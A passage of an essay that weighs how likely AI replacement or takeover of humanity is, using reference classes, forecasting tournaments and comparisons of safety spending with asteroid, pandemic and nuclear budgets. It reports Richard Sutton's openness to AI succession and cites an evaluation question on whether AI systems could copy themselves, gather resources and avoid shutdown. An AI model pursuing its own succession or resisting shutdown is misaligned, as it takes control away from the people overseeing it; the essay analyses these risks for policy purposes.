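How much attention replacement deserves depends partly on whether some successors would be welcome. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of replacement, and half of the possible successors would make the future worthless while the other half would make it as good as one that humans ran. Someone who counts every replacement as a total loss sees a 20 per cent risk, while someone who would welcome the good successors sees a 10 per cent risk, which still calls for a great deal of attention. The second person can reduce the risk either by making replacement less likely or by making a good successor more likely if replacement happens.

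Sutton's position fits this second case better than his more provocative remarks suggest. Yudkowsky and Soares quote him asking, about a future in which AIs kill everyone, whether it is "so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". But he told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that people should try to make the future good. The commentary *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* interprets him as wanting people to choose deliberately among AI-dominated futures. This is a little generous, because he also called it "kind of aggressive" to insist on how the future must evolve, and advised people to concentrate on their own local goals. He did agree that any change should be voluntary. A voluntary change would be a handover rather than a replacement, but people could consent to it only if they knew something about the successor. They would want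 to know whether it was conscious, what it valued and what would happen to the humans still alive, and finding out would take a lot of research.

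## Which past cases show how likely replacement is

In the alien story, the right size of response depended heavily on the chance that the visitors were real. The story gives no way to estimate that chance, so people have looked for past cases that resemble the arrival of more capable machines. They have proposed several reference classes, including jumps in economic growth, failed prophecies of a new world, ambitious research goals, and meetings between groups of unequal ability. Growth and research goals bear mainly on whether such machines will arrive and when, while meetings between unequal groups bear on who ends up in control if they do.

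### Jumps in economic growth

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article, Robin Hanson divided the human past into eras of steady growth with sudden switches between them. The number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every quarter of a million years. Farming communities doubled about every 900 years, some 250 times as fast. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years, which is 60 times as fast again. If a third switch were as large as either of these, simple division gives a new doubling time of between three weeks and three months. (Hanson's own figure is a week to a month.)

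Hanson also used the eras to guess when the next switch would come. The hunting economy doubled nine times before farming took over, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry did. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so by this count the next switch is overdue. If the right comparison is the much earlier era of animal brain growth, which lasted 16 doublings, the switch would come around 2075. He thought machines that could do human mental work were the most likely cause, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and no improvement to one small sector could speed up the whole economy so much.

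Hanson doubted that robots well integrated into the economy would exterminate people, but his forecast still comes close to replacement. He expected that most income would no longer come from human labour, and that fast machine minds in positions of authority would displace slow human committees and regulators.

Hanson regards the growth speedups before farming as speculative, which leaves only two, the shifts to farming and to industry. These show that growth can speed up enormously, but two cases are too few to predict when it will happen again.

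Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, replaced the separate eras with one curve. He took estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and assumed that the growth rate rises with the size of the economy:

growth rate = *s* × *Y*ᴮ,

where *Y* is world output and *s* and *B* are constants. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he put *B* at about 0.55. Each doubling of the economy then raises its growth rate by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68 per cent as long. If one doubling takes 20 years, the next takes about 14 and the one after that about 9. The times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 63 years. Once Roodman had added random shocks and fitted the model to the data, the median date for infinite output was 2047, give or take 16 years.

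Output can't become infinite, and Roodman takes the result as a sign that the human economy is unstable. Technology causes the instability. Suppose an economy doubles its workers, factories and skills, which doubles its output. If it also doubles its technology, output doubles again, and the economy has four times as much to invest. If it invests in the same proportions, every input, including technology, triples in the next round, and output reaches 36 times its original level.

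The curve fits some periods badly. When Roodman fitted the model to the data before a given date and used it to predict the next figure, growth in the nineteenth century was far higher than predicted, and growth since 1990 was lower. An earlier projection of the same kind did worse. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues extended a curve of world population and calculated, partly as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Instead, its growth rate peaked in 1968 and has since halved.

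Much of the older data is also close to guesswork. According to Asterisk's *GDP We Really Don’t Know How Good We Have It*, the economic historian Gregory Clark called one widely used set of figures for the years before 1820 fictions. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel traced an influential series of population estimates for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He found very little evidence that growth accelerated steadily before the Industrial Revolution, and thought a one-off jump explained the record at least as well.

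A commenter on Garfinkel's post accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are very noisy, but pointed out that growth clearly accelerated after 1500, when the data are better. Roodman answered that growth may well have come in jumps, but that Hanson also assumes this and still expects another huge jump. That answer helps only if more jumps are to come, and Roodman himself gave significant weight to the possibility that they are all in the past.

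In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) notes that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although growth in world output accelerated greatly over the past 10,000. He explains both facts by population. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. This loop weakened when richer families began to have fewer children. Machines that could do human work would restore it, because an economy could use its extra output to build more of them. The growth record therefore supports the forecast that change could become very fast if machines can do nearly all human work, but it is much weaker evidence about whether anyone will build such machines.

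### Failed prophecies of a new world

A LessWrong user called taw reached the opposite conclusion by using a different reference class. *Reference class of the unclassreferenceable* discusses belief in the singularity, a sudden transformation of the world that people usually expect superhuman AI to cause. Taw put this belief in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", which is huge, and gave the class's success rate as 0 per cent.

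Another user, Larks, pointed to the 1890s alarm about coal running out and the 1960s food scares. Both had plausible details behind them. Someone who ignored those details and looked at other 20-year periods since 1800 would have expected the economy to keep growing at 2 or 3 per cent a year, and would have been right.

A run of failed prophecies never justifies giving the next one a probability of zero. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed that after *n* failures and no successes, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). By this rule, a thousand failed prophecies would leave the next one with a chance of about 0.1 per cent. The record of prophecies of human extinction can also contain only failures, because nobody would survive to record one that came true.

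Which cases taw counted matters even more than the arithmetic. In 1700, a prediction that most people in rich countries would leave farming, live in cities and fly between continents would have been a prediction of a new world, and it would have come true. Taw's answer to such examples was that these changes were gradual. But replacement could be gradual too, and if so, it should be grouped with industrialisation rather than with the Last Judgement.

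Yudkowsky replied to taw with the same kind of argument. He put taw's scepticism in the class "beliefs the future will be just like the past" and said that class also had a success rate of zero.

The same discussion produced a better test, which is to look for independent evidence of whether something is possible. Before the Wright brothers, every attempt at powered flight in a heavier-than-air machine had failed, and so has every attempt at perpetual motion, before and since. People couldn't tell the two apart by counting failures, but they could by other evidence, because physics gave independent reasons to think perpetual motion impossible, while birds showed that heavy things could fly. Human brains likewise show that matter can be arranged to think at a human level, though they don't show that people can build something better, or that it would take control.

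A user called Roko explained that reference classes work because cases that look alike often share the hidden causes that decide how they turn out. Medieval prophets and AI forecasters may share one such cause, since people are drawn to dramatic stories about the end of the world. This is a good reason to trust AI forecasters less, but another failed prophet is more evidence of the same cause and shouldn't lower that trust much further.

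### Ambitious research goals

Scientists have often set out to build something difficult and eventually succeeded. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only how long people had tried to build it, how much effort had gone into it, and that nobody had yet succeeded. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost.

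Davidson began with Laplace's rule. AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The rule then gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in the next year, and a 20 per cent chance by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected these figures because the rule starts from a 50 per cent chance of success in the first year. It would have implied a 91 per cent chance of AGI within the first ten years, and large research projects are much harder than that implies.

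His own rule lets the forecaster choose the starting point. If the chance in the first year is 1/*N*, then after *n* years of failure

chance in the next year = 1/(*N* + *n*/*v*),

where *v* measures how firmly the forecaster holds the original estimate. Suppose the first-year chance was 1 in 100. After 50 failures it falls to 1 in 600 if *v* is 0.1, to 1 in 150 if *v* is 1, and only to 1 in 105 if *v* is 10. Davidson thought the middle result was the most reasonable.

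With his preferred starting chance of 1 in 300 and *v* = 1, the chance for 2021 is 1/364. The chance of failing every year from 2021 to 2036 is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379,

or 95.8 per cent. That leaves 4.2 per cent for success.

Sixty-four years without AGI lowered the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Anyone who first thought AGI would probably take centuries should not have expected it by 2020, so they learn little from its absence. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the same rule gives a chance of 1 in 370 for the following year and 2.6 per cent for the ten years to 2036. The latter is down from 4.2 per cent, mostly because fewer years are left.

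The result depends almost entirely on the first-year chance, which Davidson estimated from four reference classes. The last column below shows what his rule gives for each class when *v* = 1.

| Reference class | First-year chance it suggests | How informative Davidson found it | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to develop | above 1/3000; cautious estimate 1/300; optimistic estimate 1/50 | most | above 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% |
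| High-impact technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100 | weakly | below 8.9% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat | below 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least | about 6.4% |

The first class contains 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Davidson chose them from fields known for succeeding, so he lowered his cautious estimate. The second class guards against giving too many technologies a high chance of success. A reader of *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines*, a forum post announcing the work, observed that the method should apply equally to mind reading or to halting ageing. Davidson had anticipated this problem, because if ten such technologies each had a high chance of being developed in any given year, several would arrive every decade, which does not happen.

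Counting years also ignores how much work goes into each one, so Davidson tried counting researchers' time instead, and then the computing power used to develop AI systems. Both were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain a disproportionately large number of attempts. His central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 rose to 8 per cent with researchers' time and 15 per cent with computing power. He then combined the three methods, allowed for the possibility that AGI is impossible, and estimated a chance of about 8 per cent by 2036, with a range of 1 to 18 per cent, and about 20 per cent by 2100.

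A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objected that research has no clear "first trial", so the chance of success in the first year is meaningless. Davidson argues that his results depend on the numbers he chooses, and that treating research as a series of separate attempts makes little difference. This answers the mathematical objection better than the practical one about how to choose the numbers, since he calls all his arguments for them fairly weak.

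A bigger limitation in 2026 is that Davidson deliberately left out evidence about how close researchers are to AGI and how fast they are approaching it. The forecasters Aguirre cited used such evidence and gave a 25 per cent chance of AGI within one to two years, three times the chance Davidson's method gave for 16 years.

Forecasts made from the inside also have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala examined 257 predictions about AI going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave some indication of a date. The experts disagreed widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. This is a reason to distrust any precise date, but not to think AGI is far away, since the predictions could be wrong in either direction.

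### Meetings between unequal groups

None of this shows what would happen after more capable machines arrived. To judge that, people look to cases in which one group met another with much greater abilities, including the case of the gorillas. Neanderthals disappeared after modern humans spread into Europe and Asia. The Aztec and Inca empires lost control of their own affairs within a few decades of meeting the Spanish.

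Other encounters went better for the weaker side. American warships forced Japan to open its ports in the 1850s, but Japan adopted foreign technology and stayed independent. Ethiopia defeated an Italian invasion in 1896. Rats and crows live well among humans but have no say in human decisions.

These cases support a substantial chance of losing control, but they don't show how large it is. They also differ from AI in ways that could make the chance lower or higher. The Spanish had help from local allies and from diseases to which the Aztecs and Incas had no immunity, so superior ability was only part of the reason they won. None of the weaker groups had designed the stronger one, as people design AI. But Japan could catch up because its people were as intelligent as the Americans, and humans facing a superintelligence couldn't count on catching up.

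Even people who agree on the past cases can draw different forecasts from them. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Hanson said that the obvious outside view of meeting aliens was based on earlier examples of contact. Averaging those examples gives a grim forecast. Yudkowsky asked why one shouldn't instead notice that contacts had become more peaceful as technology advanced, extend that trend, and expect extremely peaceful aliens.

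### Choosing between the classes

Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and the classes often have different frequencies. An insurer estimating the life expectancy of a 50-year-old cyclist who smokes would get different answers from data on smokers, cyclists and people aged 50. Alan Hájek, a philosopher who reviewed Davidson's report, has argued that the problem also affects people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief rather than frequencies, because they still have to decide which facts to base their beliefs on.

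An insurer can collect more data on smokers and cyclists and estimate how each factor changes the death rate, but nobody can do that for replacement. Yudkowsky's post calls the result "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. His own class had two earlier members, the origin of life and the appearance of human design, and he concluded from it that people who expect things to continue as before will be badly wrong. He admitted that this proved little. If AI suddenly transformed the world, people would afterwards compare it to the origin of life, and if nothing happened, they would compare it to the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

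Yudkowsky mainly objected to people using the outside view to end discussions. The experiments that support the outside view concern tasks such as Christmas shopping. In one, people who described detailed plans expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who were only asked for a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. The shoppers would have predicted better by asking when they had finished last year. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. He didn't think farming, industry and self-improving AI were similar enough for this, so he preferred to reason about causes and accept that the predictions would be weak and vague.

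Hanson replied that he had spent far more time on Yudkowsky's arguments than someone trying to end a discussion would have. He saw outside and inside views as lying on a continuum, with outside views relying on surface features that have proved useful in many settings and inside views relying on deeper concepts and longer chains of inference. He thought Yudkowsky should examine the track record of people who had reasoned with concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improving" before relying on those concepts himself.

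Both of them have a point, which leaves forecasters with only weak methods. The shopping experiments provide very little evidence about AI, but causal reasoning about AI has no proven record either, and the predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected give little reason for confidence in it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had once urged people to use the outside view more, later proposed dropping the term because people were applying it to many different methods, such as extending a trend, deferring to experts, or dismissing an idea because it sounded strange. People then gave these methods the credibility that reference classes had earned in experiments. He suggested that people instead name the method they were using. Roodman has also warned against taking the distinction between inside and outside views too seriously, since both his smooth curve and Hanson's jumps could count as outside views.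 He still found it useful to set the details of history aside for a while, because the conflict between the two views makes people re-examine their assumptions.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction by AI should not guide policy. An insurer can justify a probability by pointing to thousands of similar drivers, but there are no comparable cases for human extinction by AI. They therefore consider a forecast of 1 or 10 per cent a guess, although it looks like a measurement. They accept that by the time concrete evidence of an existential risk appears it may be too late, but they point out that governments have to prioritise and don't worry much about alien invasions.

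Their critics answered that a number, even for a unique event, conveys more than words such as "possible" or "unlikely", and makes it easier to hold forecasters to what they said. One reader of the essay added that someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk can't also be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary. Another pointed out that the aliens in Russell's story would also fall outside every familiar class, and people would still be right to worry.

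Narayanan and Kapoor are right to object to false precision. A law that took effect when the estimated risk passed 5 per cent would be a bad law, because no method can distinguish a 4 per cent risk from a 6 per cent one. But a government that uses no probabilities still has to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk, and spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or can't be reduced.

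### What a tournament of forecasters found

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether argument would bring forecasters closer to agreement. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had excellent records of predicting world events over short periods, and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. They made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3 per cent. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

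To find out why, the institute then brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics for eight weeks, and asked them to look for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the end, the median worried participant still gave about a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic about 0.1 per cent. The best question they found that would be answered by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

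The two groups' forecasts were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave roughly a 30 per cent chance that AI would bring about some very bad outcome for humanity, and the worried group gave roughly 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how quickly the world changes, and the sceptics expected it to change slowly.

The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament both underestimated progress on several AI tests, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave 8.6 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

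These results don't show that 0.38 per cent was too low, because a machine can solve olympiad problems without taking control of anything. The institute also found that forecasters who worried more about extinction were no more accurate than those who worried less across all the short-range questions. But sceptics whose low estimates depended on slow progress in AI now have less reason for them.

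### Combining the estimates

Someone who can't decide between two classes doesn't have to pick one. Suppose a reader thinks it 90 per cent likely that replacement belongs with failed prophecies, which give it a 0.1 per cent chance this century. The reader puts the other 10 per cent on a less comforting picture, in which more capable machines have an even chance of arriving and, if they do, a 60 per cent chance of taking over. That picture gives 30 per cent. The combined estimate is

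0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% = 0.09% + 3% ≈ 3.1%.

The reader thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the low class applies, but still ends up with an estimate about 30 times as high as that class gives. Almost all of that estimate comes from the 10 per cent chance that the low class is the wrong one.

The class of failed prophecies makes the combined estimate very low only if the reader is nearly certain that it is the right comparison. The reader would have to give it about 97 per cent of the weight to bring the estimate below 1 per cent. At 99.9 per cent, the estimate falls to 0.13 per cent. That much confidence makes sense for perpetual motion, because the known reason earlier attempts failed also applies to the next one. Nobody has found a comparable reason why machines could not take over human decisions. How low the estimate must be for society to be able to ignore it depends on the costs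 and benefits of acting.

Anyone can abuse this method by inventing a frightening class and giving it a little weight, which raises the total. A class should therefore contain real cases, and the forecaster should be able to say why they resemble this one. A forecaster can also easily combine answers to different questions as if they answered the same one. Davidson's 20 per cent by 2100 is the chance that AGI arrives, so the forecaster has to multiply it by the chance that AGI then takes over. If that second chance were 60 per cent, as in the example, the result would be 12 per cent.

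Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, combined many reference classes in several ways, and his estimates depended greatly on the outcome. His estimates of the chance that AGI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03 and 4 per cent. His estimates of the share of today's human resources that AGI would control were much higher, from 5 to 60 per cent, with averages between about 16 and 26 per cent. Most of the classes didn't support odds of doom above one half. The tournament's 0.38 per cent was an estimate of extinction, so it is compatible with a much higher estimate of replacement.

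The weights should also change as evidence comes in. Suppose AI's progress so far was five times as likely if the less comforting picture is right as if failed prophecies are the right class. The odds against that picture then fall from 9:1 to 9:5, its weight rises from 10 to about 36 per cent, and the combined estimate rises from 3.1 to nearly 11 per cent. Several years without further progress would lower the estimate again.

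## What society spends on other dangers and on safety in other industries

Someone who has estimated the chance of replacement still has to turn that estimate into a budget. Parity reasoning does this by inferring how much attention a danger deserves from how much society gives to others of similar probability and size. Suppose a family insures its house against fire but not against flood, although a flood is as likely and would do as much damage. Either the family is overpaying for fire insurance or it needs flood insurance too. The comparison shows that the two decisions are inconsistent, but not which one the family should change.

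### The 2023 statement

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers, executives and others signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had won the Turing Award for their work on AI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

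The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the sentence that people signed contains no claim about the risk's size and no spending figure. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people can find it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The statement is better evidence that prominent people took the danger seriously than of how much they wanted governments to spend.

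It would also be hard to turn into a budget, because pandemics and nuclear war get very different amounts. In its 2023 budget, the Biden administration requested $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for pandemics and other biological threats, or about $17.6 billion a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, spends somewhat over €150 million a year on those inspections, about a hundredth as much. The IAEA has a little under 300 inspectors, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had more than 10,000 employees before the cuts of 2025, though most of them worked on everyday diseases. A government could therefore claim to give AI equal priority whether it assigned a few hundred people to it or many thousands.

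### Five dangers and their budgets

Spending on asteroid defence is the best documented. NASA's *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement* (2025) requested $304.2 million for planetary defence, the work of finding asteroids and comets that might hit Earth and learning to deflect them. Most of the money, $266.3 million, was for NEO Surveyor, a space telescope to look for dangerous asteroids. Congress gave the telescope $300 million instead, according to The Planetary Society's *You just saved NASA's budget*. NASA had not released its spending plan for the year when the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Budget Request* appeared in April 2026, so the request is the safer figure for the whole programme. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, put the chance that an asteroid or comet destroys humanity's long-term potential at about one in a million per century.

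Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* supplies most of the figures for pandemics and nuclear war. They infer a 1 per cent annual chance of a pandemic as bad as Covid-19 because such pandemics have occurred about once a century. They cite Ord's estimate of a 5 per cent chance of full-scale nuclear war over the next hundred years, and their own estimate is around 3 per cent. They also cite a collection of expert forecasts that gives a 0.38 per cent annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32 per cent over a century at a constant rate. That figure may be higher partly because the forecasts cover smaller wars as well as full-scale ones.

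The research group Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.9 trillion of climate finance worldwide in 2023. The last row of the table is the Year 2000 repair, in which programmers corrected software that stored years as two digits and so might have read 2000 as 1900. The US Department of Commerce estimated in 1999 that the repair would cost the country about $100 billion between 1995 and 2001.

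| Danger | Spending per year | Estimated probability | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | $304 million (NASA request, 2026) | 1 in 1,000,000 per century | all 8.2 billion people, in the worst case |
| Pandemic as bad as Covid-19 | $17.6 billion (US request, 2023, for all biological threats) | 1% per year | $16 trillion and 1.2 million deaths in the US |
| Full-scale nuclear war | over €150 million (IAEA inspections) | 3–5% per century | about 5 billion deaths |
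| Climate change | $1.9 trillion (worldwide, 2023) | already happening | from a few per cent of world output to more than a tenth |
| Year 2000 fault | $14 billion (US average, 1995–2001) | near certain in unrepaired software | disputed |

The spending column mixes different things. The pandemic figure is the amount a president requested, and much of the climate figure pays for power stations, railways and electric cars that people would partly have bought anyway. The nuclear row depends most on what one counts. The Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. Supporters of deterrence would call this spending on preventing nuclear war, while opponents would say it pays for the danger itself. At a 5 per cent chance per century, nuclear war kills an expected 2.5 million people a year. The world therefore spends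 about $70 per expected death if one counts only inspections, or about $38,000 if one counts only American nuclear forces.

### The asteroid ratio

To apply parity reasoning to AI, one divides the spending on another danger by its probability times its loss. For asteroids, the expected number of deaths per year is the chance per century, divided by 100, times the world's population:

(1/1,000,000) ÷ 100 × 8.2 billion = 82.

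The ratio is then

$304.2 million ÷ 82 ≈ $3.7 million per expected death.

This calculation assumes that the catastrophe in Ord's estimate kills everyone. In 2010, a committee of the US National Research Council used a different method and reached a similar total, an average of 91 deaths a year from asteroids of all sizes. With that figure, spending would be about $3.3 million per expected death.

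If AI had a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone this century, the expected toll would be 820,000 deaths a year. Spending $3.7 million per expected death, as society does on asteroids, would take about $3 trillion a year.

A comparison with pandemics gives a very different answer. A 1 per cent annual chance of 1.2 million American deaths means 12,000 expected deaths a year, so the $17.6 billion request comes to about $1.5 million per expected death. If AI has a 1 per cent chance per century of killing all 330 million Americans, it causes 33,000 expected deaths a year. Spending the same amount per expected death on AI would take about $49 billion.

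| Chance that AI kills everyone this century | Annual sum at the asteroid ratio | Annual sum at the pandemic ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | $3 billion | $49 million |
| 0.01% | $30 billion | $490 million |
| 0.1% | $300 billion | $4.9 billion |
| 1% | $3 trillion | $49 billion |
| 10% | $30 trillion | $490 billion |

The government spends about 60 times as much per expected American death on asteroids as on pandemics. Asteroids kill an expected 3.3 Americans a year, so the government spends about $92 million for each expected American death from asteroids, against about $1.5 million for each one from pandemics.

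At the top of the range, the asteroid ratio gives absurd results. Ord puts the existential risk from AI at 10 per cent over a century, for which the ratio implies spending $30 trillion a year, roughly what the whole American economy produces. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament gave AI a 0.38 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100. Even that estimate implies spending more than $1 trillion a year at the asteroid ratio, compared with about $18 billion at the pandemic ratio.

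These sums also cover only deaths. A replacement that left everyone alive would add nothing to them, though many people would consider it a terrible loss.

The calculation is still useful for testing whether people's reasons are consistent. Someone who supports NASA's asteroid programme can't dismiss the risk from AI merely because disaster is improbable, unless they put the chance of disaster at around one in a million or below. They can still argue that money would do less to reduce the risk from AI than the risk from asteroids.

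### Why equal ratios are the wrong target

NASA's projections show that the ratio has little to do with the size of the danger. The agency expects to spend $81 million on planetary defence in 2028, after paying for most of NEO Surveyor. The ratio would then fall by almost three-quarters, and the sum it implies for AI at 1 per cent would fall from $3 trillion to about $800 billion, even though AI would be no less dangerous.

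Most of the asteroids the telescope is designed to find could destroy a city or a region, but not humanity. If only a tenth of the budget were for asteroids large enough to threaten humanity, every sum in the asteroid column would be ten times too high.

Spending on a danger should depend on how much good an extra dollar would do, which the ratio of spending to risk doesn't measure. Ord estimates that in an average century, the chance that an asteroid between one and ten kilometres wide hits Earth is about 1 in 6,000. Astronomers have found about 95 per cent of these asteroids and calculated that none is on course to hit Earth soon, which lowers his estimate for the next century to 1 in 120,000. During much of that search, NASA spent a few million dollars a year. When the search began, the estimated risk was about 20 times higher than it is now and the budget was less than a fiftieth of today's,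 so the ratio of spending to risk was more than a thousand times lower. Yet the early spending probably did far more good per dollar than today's does, because the biggest asteroids are the easiest to see.

A low ratio can therefore mean that the next dollar would do a lot of good, or that nobody knows how to spend it well. Suppose another $10 million a year would save one expected life if NASA spent it on asteroids and 50 if laboratories spent it on AI safety. The money should then go to AI safety, whatever the two ratios are. But if AI safety already had more money than it could use to hire competent people, the same $10 million might save nobody there, and it should go to NASA. Money is best divided so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere, and the ratios can still differ greatly under that division.

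Shulman and Thornley estimate that cutting the annual chance of another Covid-19 from 1 per cent to 0.8 per cent would be worth up to $32 billion a year to the United States, which is 0.2 per cent of a $16 trillion loss. The estimate relies on their judgement that the programmes they recommend could easily cut the risk by a fifth, not on the current budget. People can test that judgement programme by programme.

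Matching AI spending to the budget for another danger also assumes that the existing budget is about right. Shulman and Thornley conclude that the United States is seriously underspending on catastrophes of every kind. If they are right, matching AI to another neglected danger would repeat the mistake. Budgets also change for reasons unrelated to risk. NASA's recent figures shifted although nobody had revised the odds of an asteroid impact. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for all of NASA's science in 2026, and Congress provided $7.25 billion after a campaign by space enthusiasts. For 2027, the American Geophysical Union (AGU 2026) reports that a congressional committee set aside $283.7 million for NEO Surveyor, less than the $305.5 million NASA had earlier projected.

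Low spending doesn't always mean that a government is ignoring a danger, either. The Biological Weapons Convention bans an entire class of weapons, and Ord found that the body that runs it had a budget of $1.4 million a year. He thought this was far too little and recommended $80 million. But the ban costs governments almost nothing, and it may have done more than a large research programme would have. Similarly, a law that limited the training of dangerous AI systems would involve a great deal of political attention but very little public money.

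AI also differs from the other dangers in how much people spend on increasing the danger. In *Isn't the danger from smarter-than-human AI a distraction from other issues?*, another page of their book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that nuclear war and bioterrorism are real threats, but observe that investors are putting tens of billions of dollars into making AI more capable and not into creating superviruses. They compare AI companies to firms that earn more the further they enrich uranium, even though enriching it to some unknown level would ignite the atmosphere.

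Parity is a difficult standard to apply whether or not their forecast is right. The chance of an asteroid impact stays about the same from year to year whatever people do, so a budget can be judged against it. But investment may be raising the chance of losing control of AI every year, and a safety budget that matched the risk in 2023 could fall well short of it in 2026. Slowing the investment might also reduce the risk for less money than extra research would, and the ratios in the table don't compare those two options.

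### Safety's share in hazardous industries

One can also compare AI with other industries that could kill their customers or neighbours, and ask what share of their effort goes to safety. The answer depends heavily on what counts as safety.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission costs a little under $1 billion a year, a few per cent of the cost of running the country's reactors. That covers the inspectors and the people who review designs. It excludes the containment building around each reactor, the spare pumps and generators, and the hours operators spend practising for emergencies, because utilities treat these as part of making electricity.

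The Federal Aviation Administration spends less than a tenth of its budget on the office that certifies aircraft, airlines and pilots, and most of the rest on air traffic control. Since a controller's first job is to keep aircraft from colliding, safety spending could be a small part of the budget or nearly all of it, depending on whether air traffic control is counted.

The economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues estimated in 2016 that drug companies spent about $1.4 billion for each new drug they brought to market, counting failures but not the cost of tying up the money. About 69 per cent of this went to trials in people. Only part of the trial spending was for safety, because the trials also test whether a drug works. Companies would run many of them even if safety didn't concern them, since doctors want evidence before they prescribe.

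So people can find a precedent whether they argue that AI companies should spend 5 per cent on safety or 70 per cent.

Regulators in these industries usually set a standard for the result, rather than a share of spending, and leave companies to spend whatever it takes to meet it. *How to pace the US frontier*, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI, cites the FAA's rule that a catastrophic failure must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance per flight-hour. The group suggests that regulators could give AI companies a similar limit, and uses an average existential risk of 1 per cent per company per month as an example. A month has about 730 hours, so this is about 14,000 times the hourly risk that the FAA allows one aircraft, for a far worse accident. The group calls this figure "enormously high" and doubts that companies could easily meet even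 that.

The comparison with aircraft is imperfect because engineers know a lot about how planes fail. They can use wreckage and decades of flight records to work out how much a second hydraulic system lowers the risk. Nobody can yet do this for a machine more intelligent than its designers. An aircraft maker's safety budget mostly pays for methods known to work, while much of an AI safety budget would have to pay for finding such methods. Safety might therefore need a larger share of spending in AI than in a mature industry, although the research may not succeed.

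### Shares proposed for AI

The most widely cited target for AI safety spending comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which appeared in *Science* in 2024. In it, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), including Russell and Kahneman, call on major technology companies and public funders to give at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They describe this share as comparable to what goes to capabilities, and estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety.

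Bengio and colleagues give good reasons for spending more. Many of the problems are unsolved, few people have worked on them, and being unprepared would do far more harm than preparing too early. But these reasons would support a fifth or a half equally well, and the paper contains no calculation that leads to a third. The money would also go to many problems besides loss of control, such as reducing bias, making systems reliable in unfamiliar situations, and defending against people who misuse them. A company could therefore meet the target while doing little about replacement. Bengio and colleagues also say they don't know whether technical work can solve the central problems in time.

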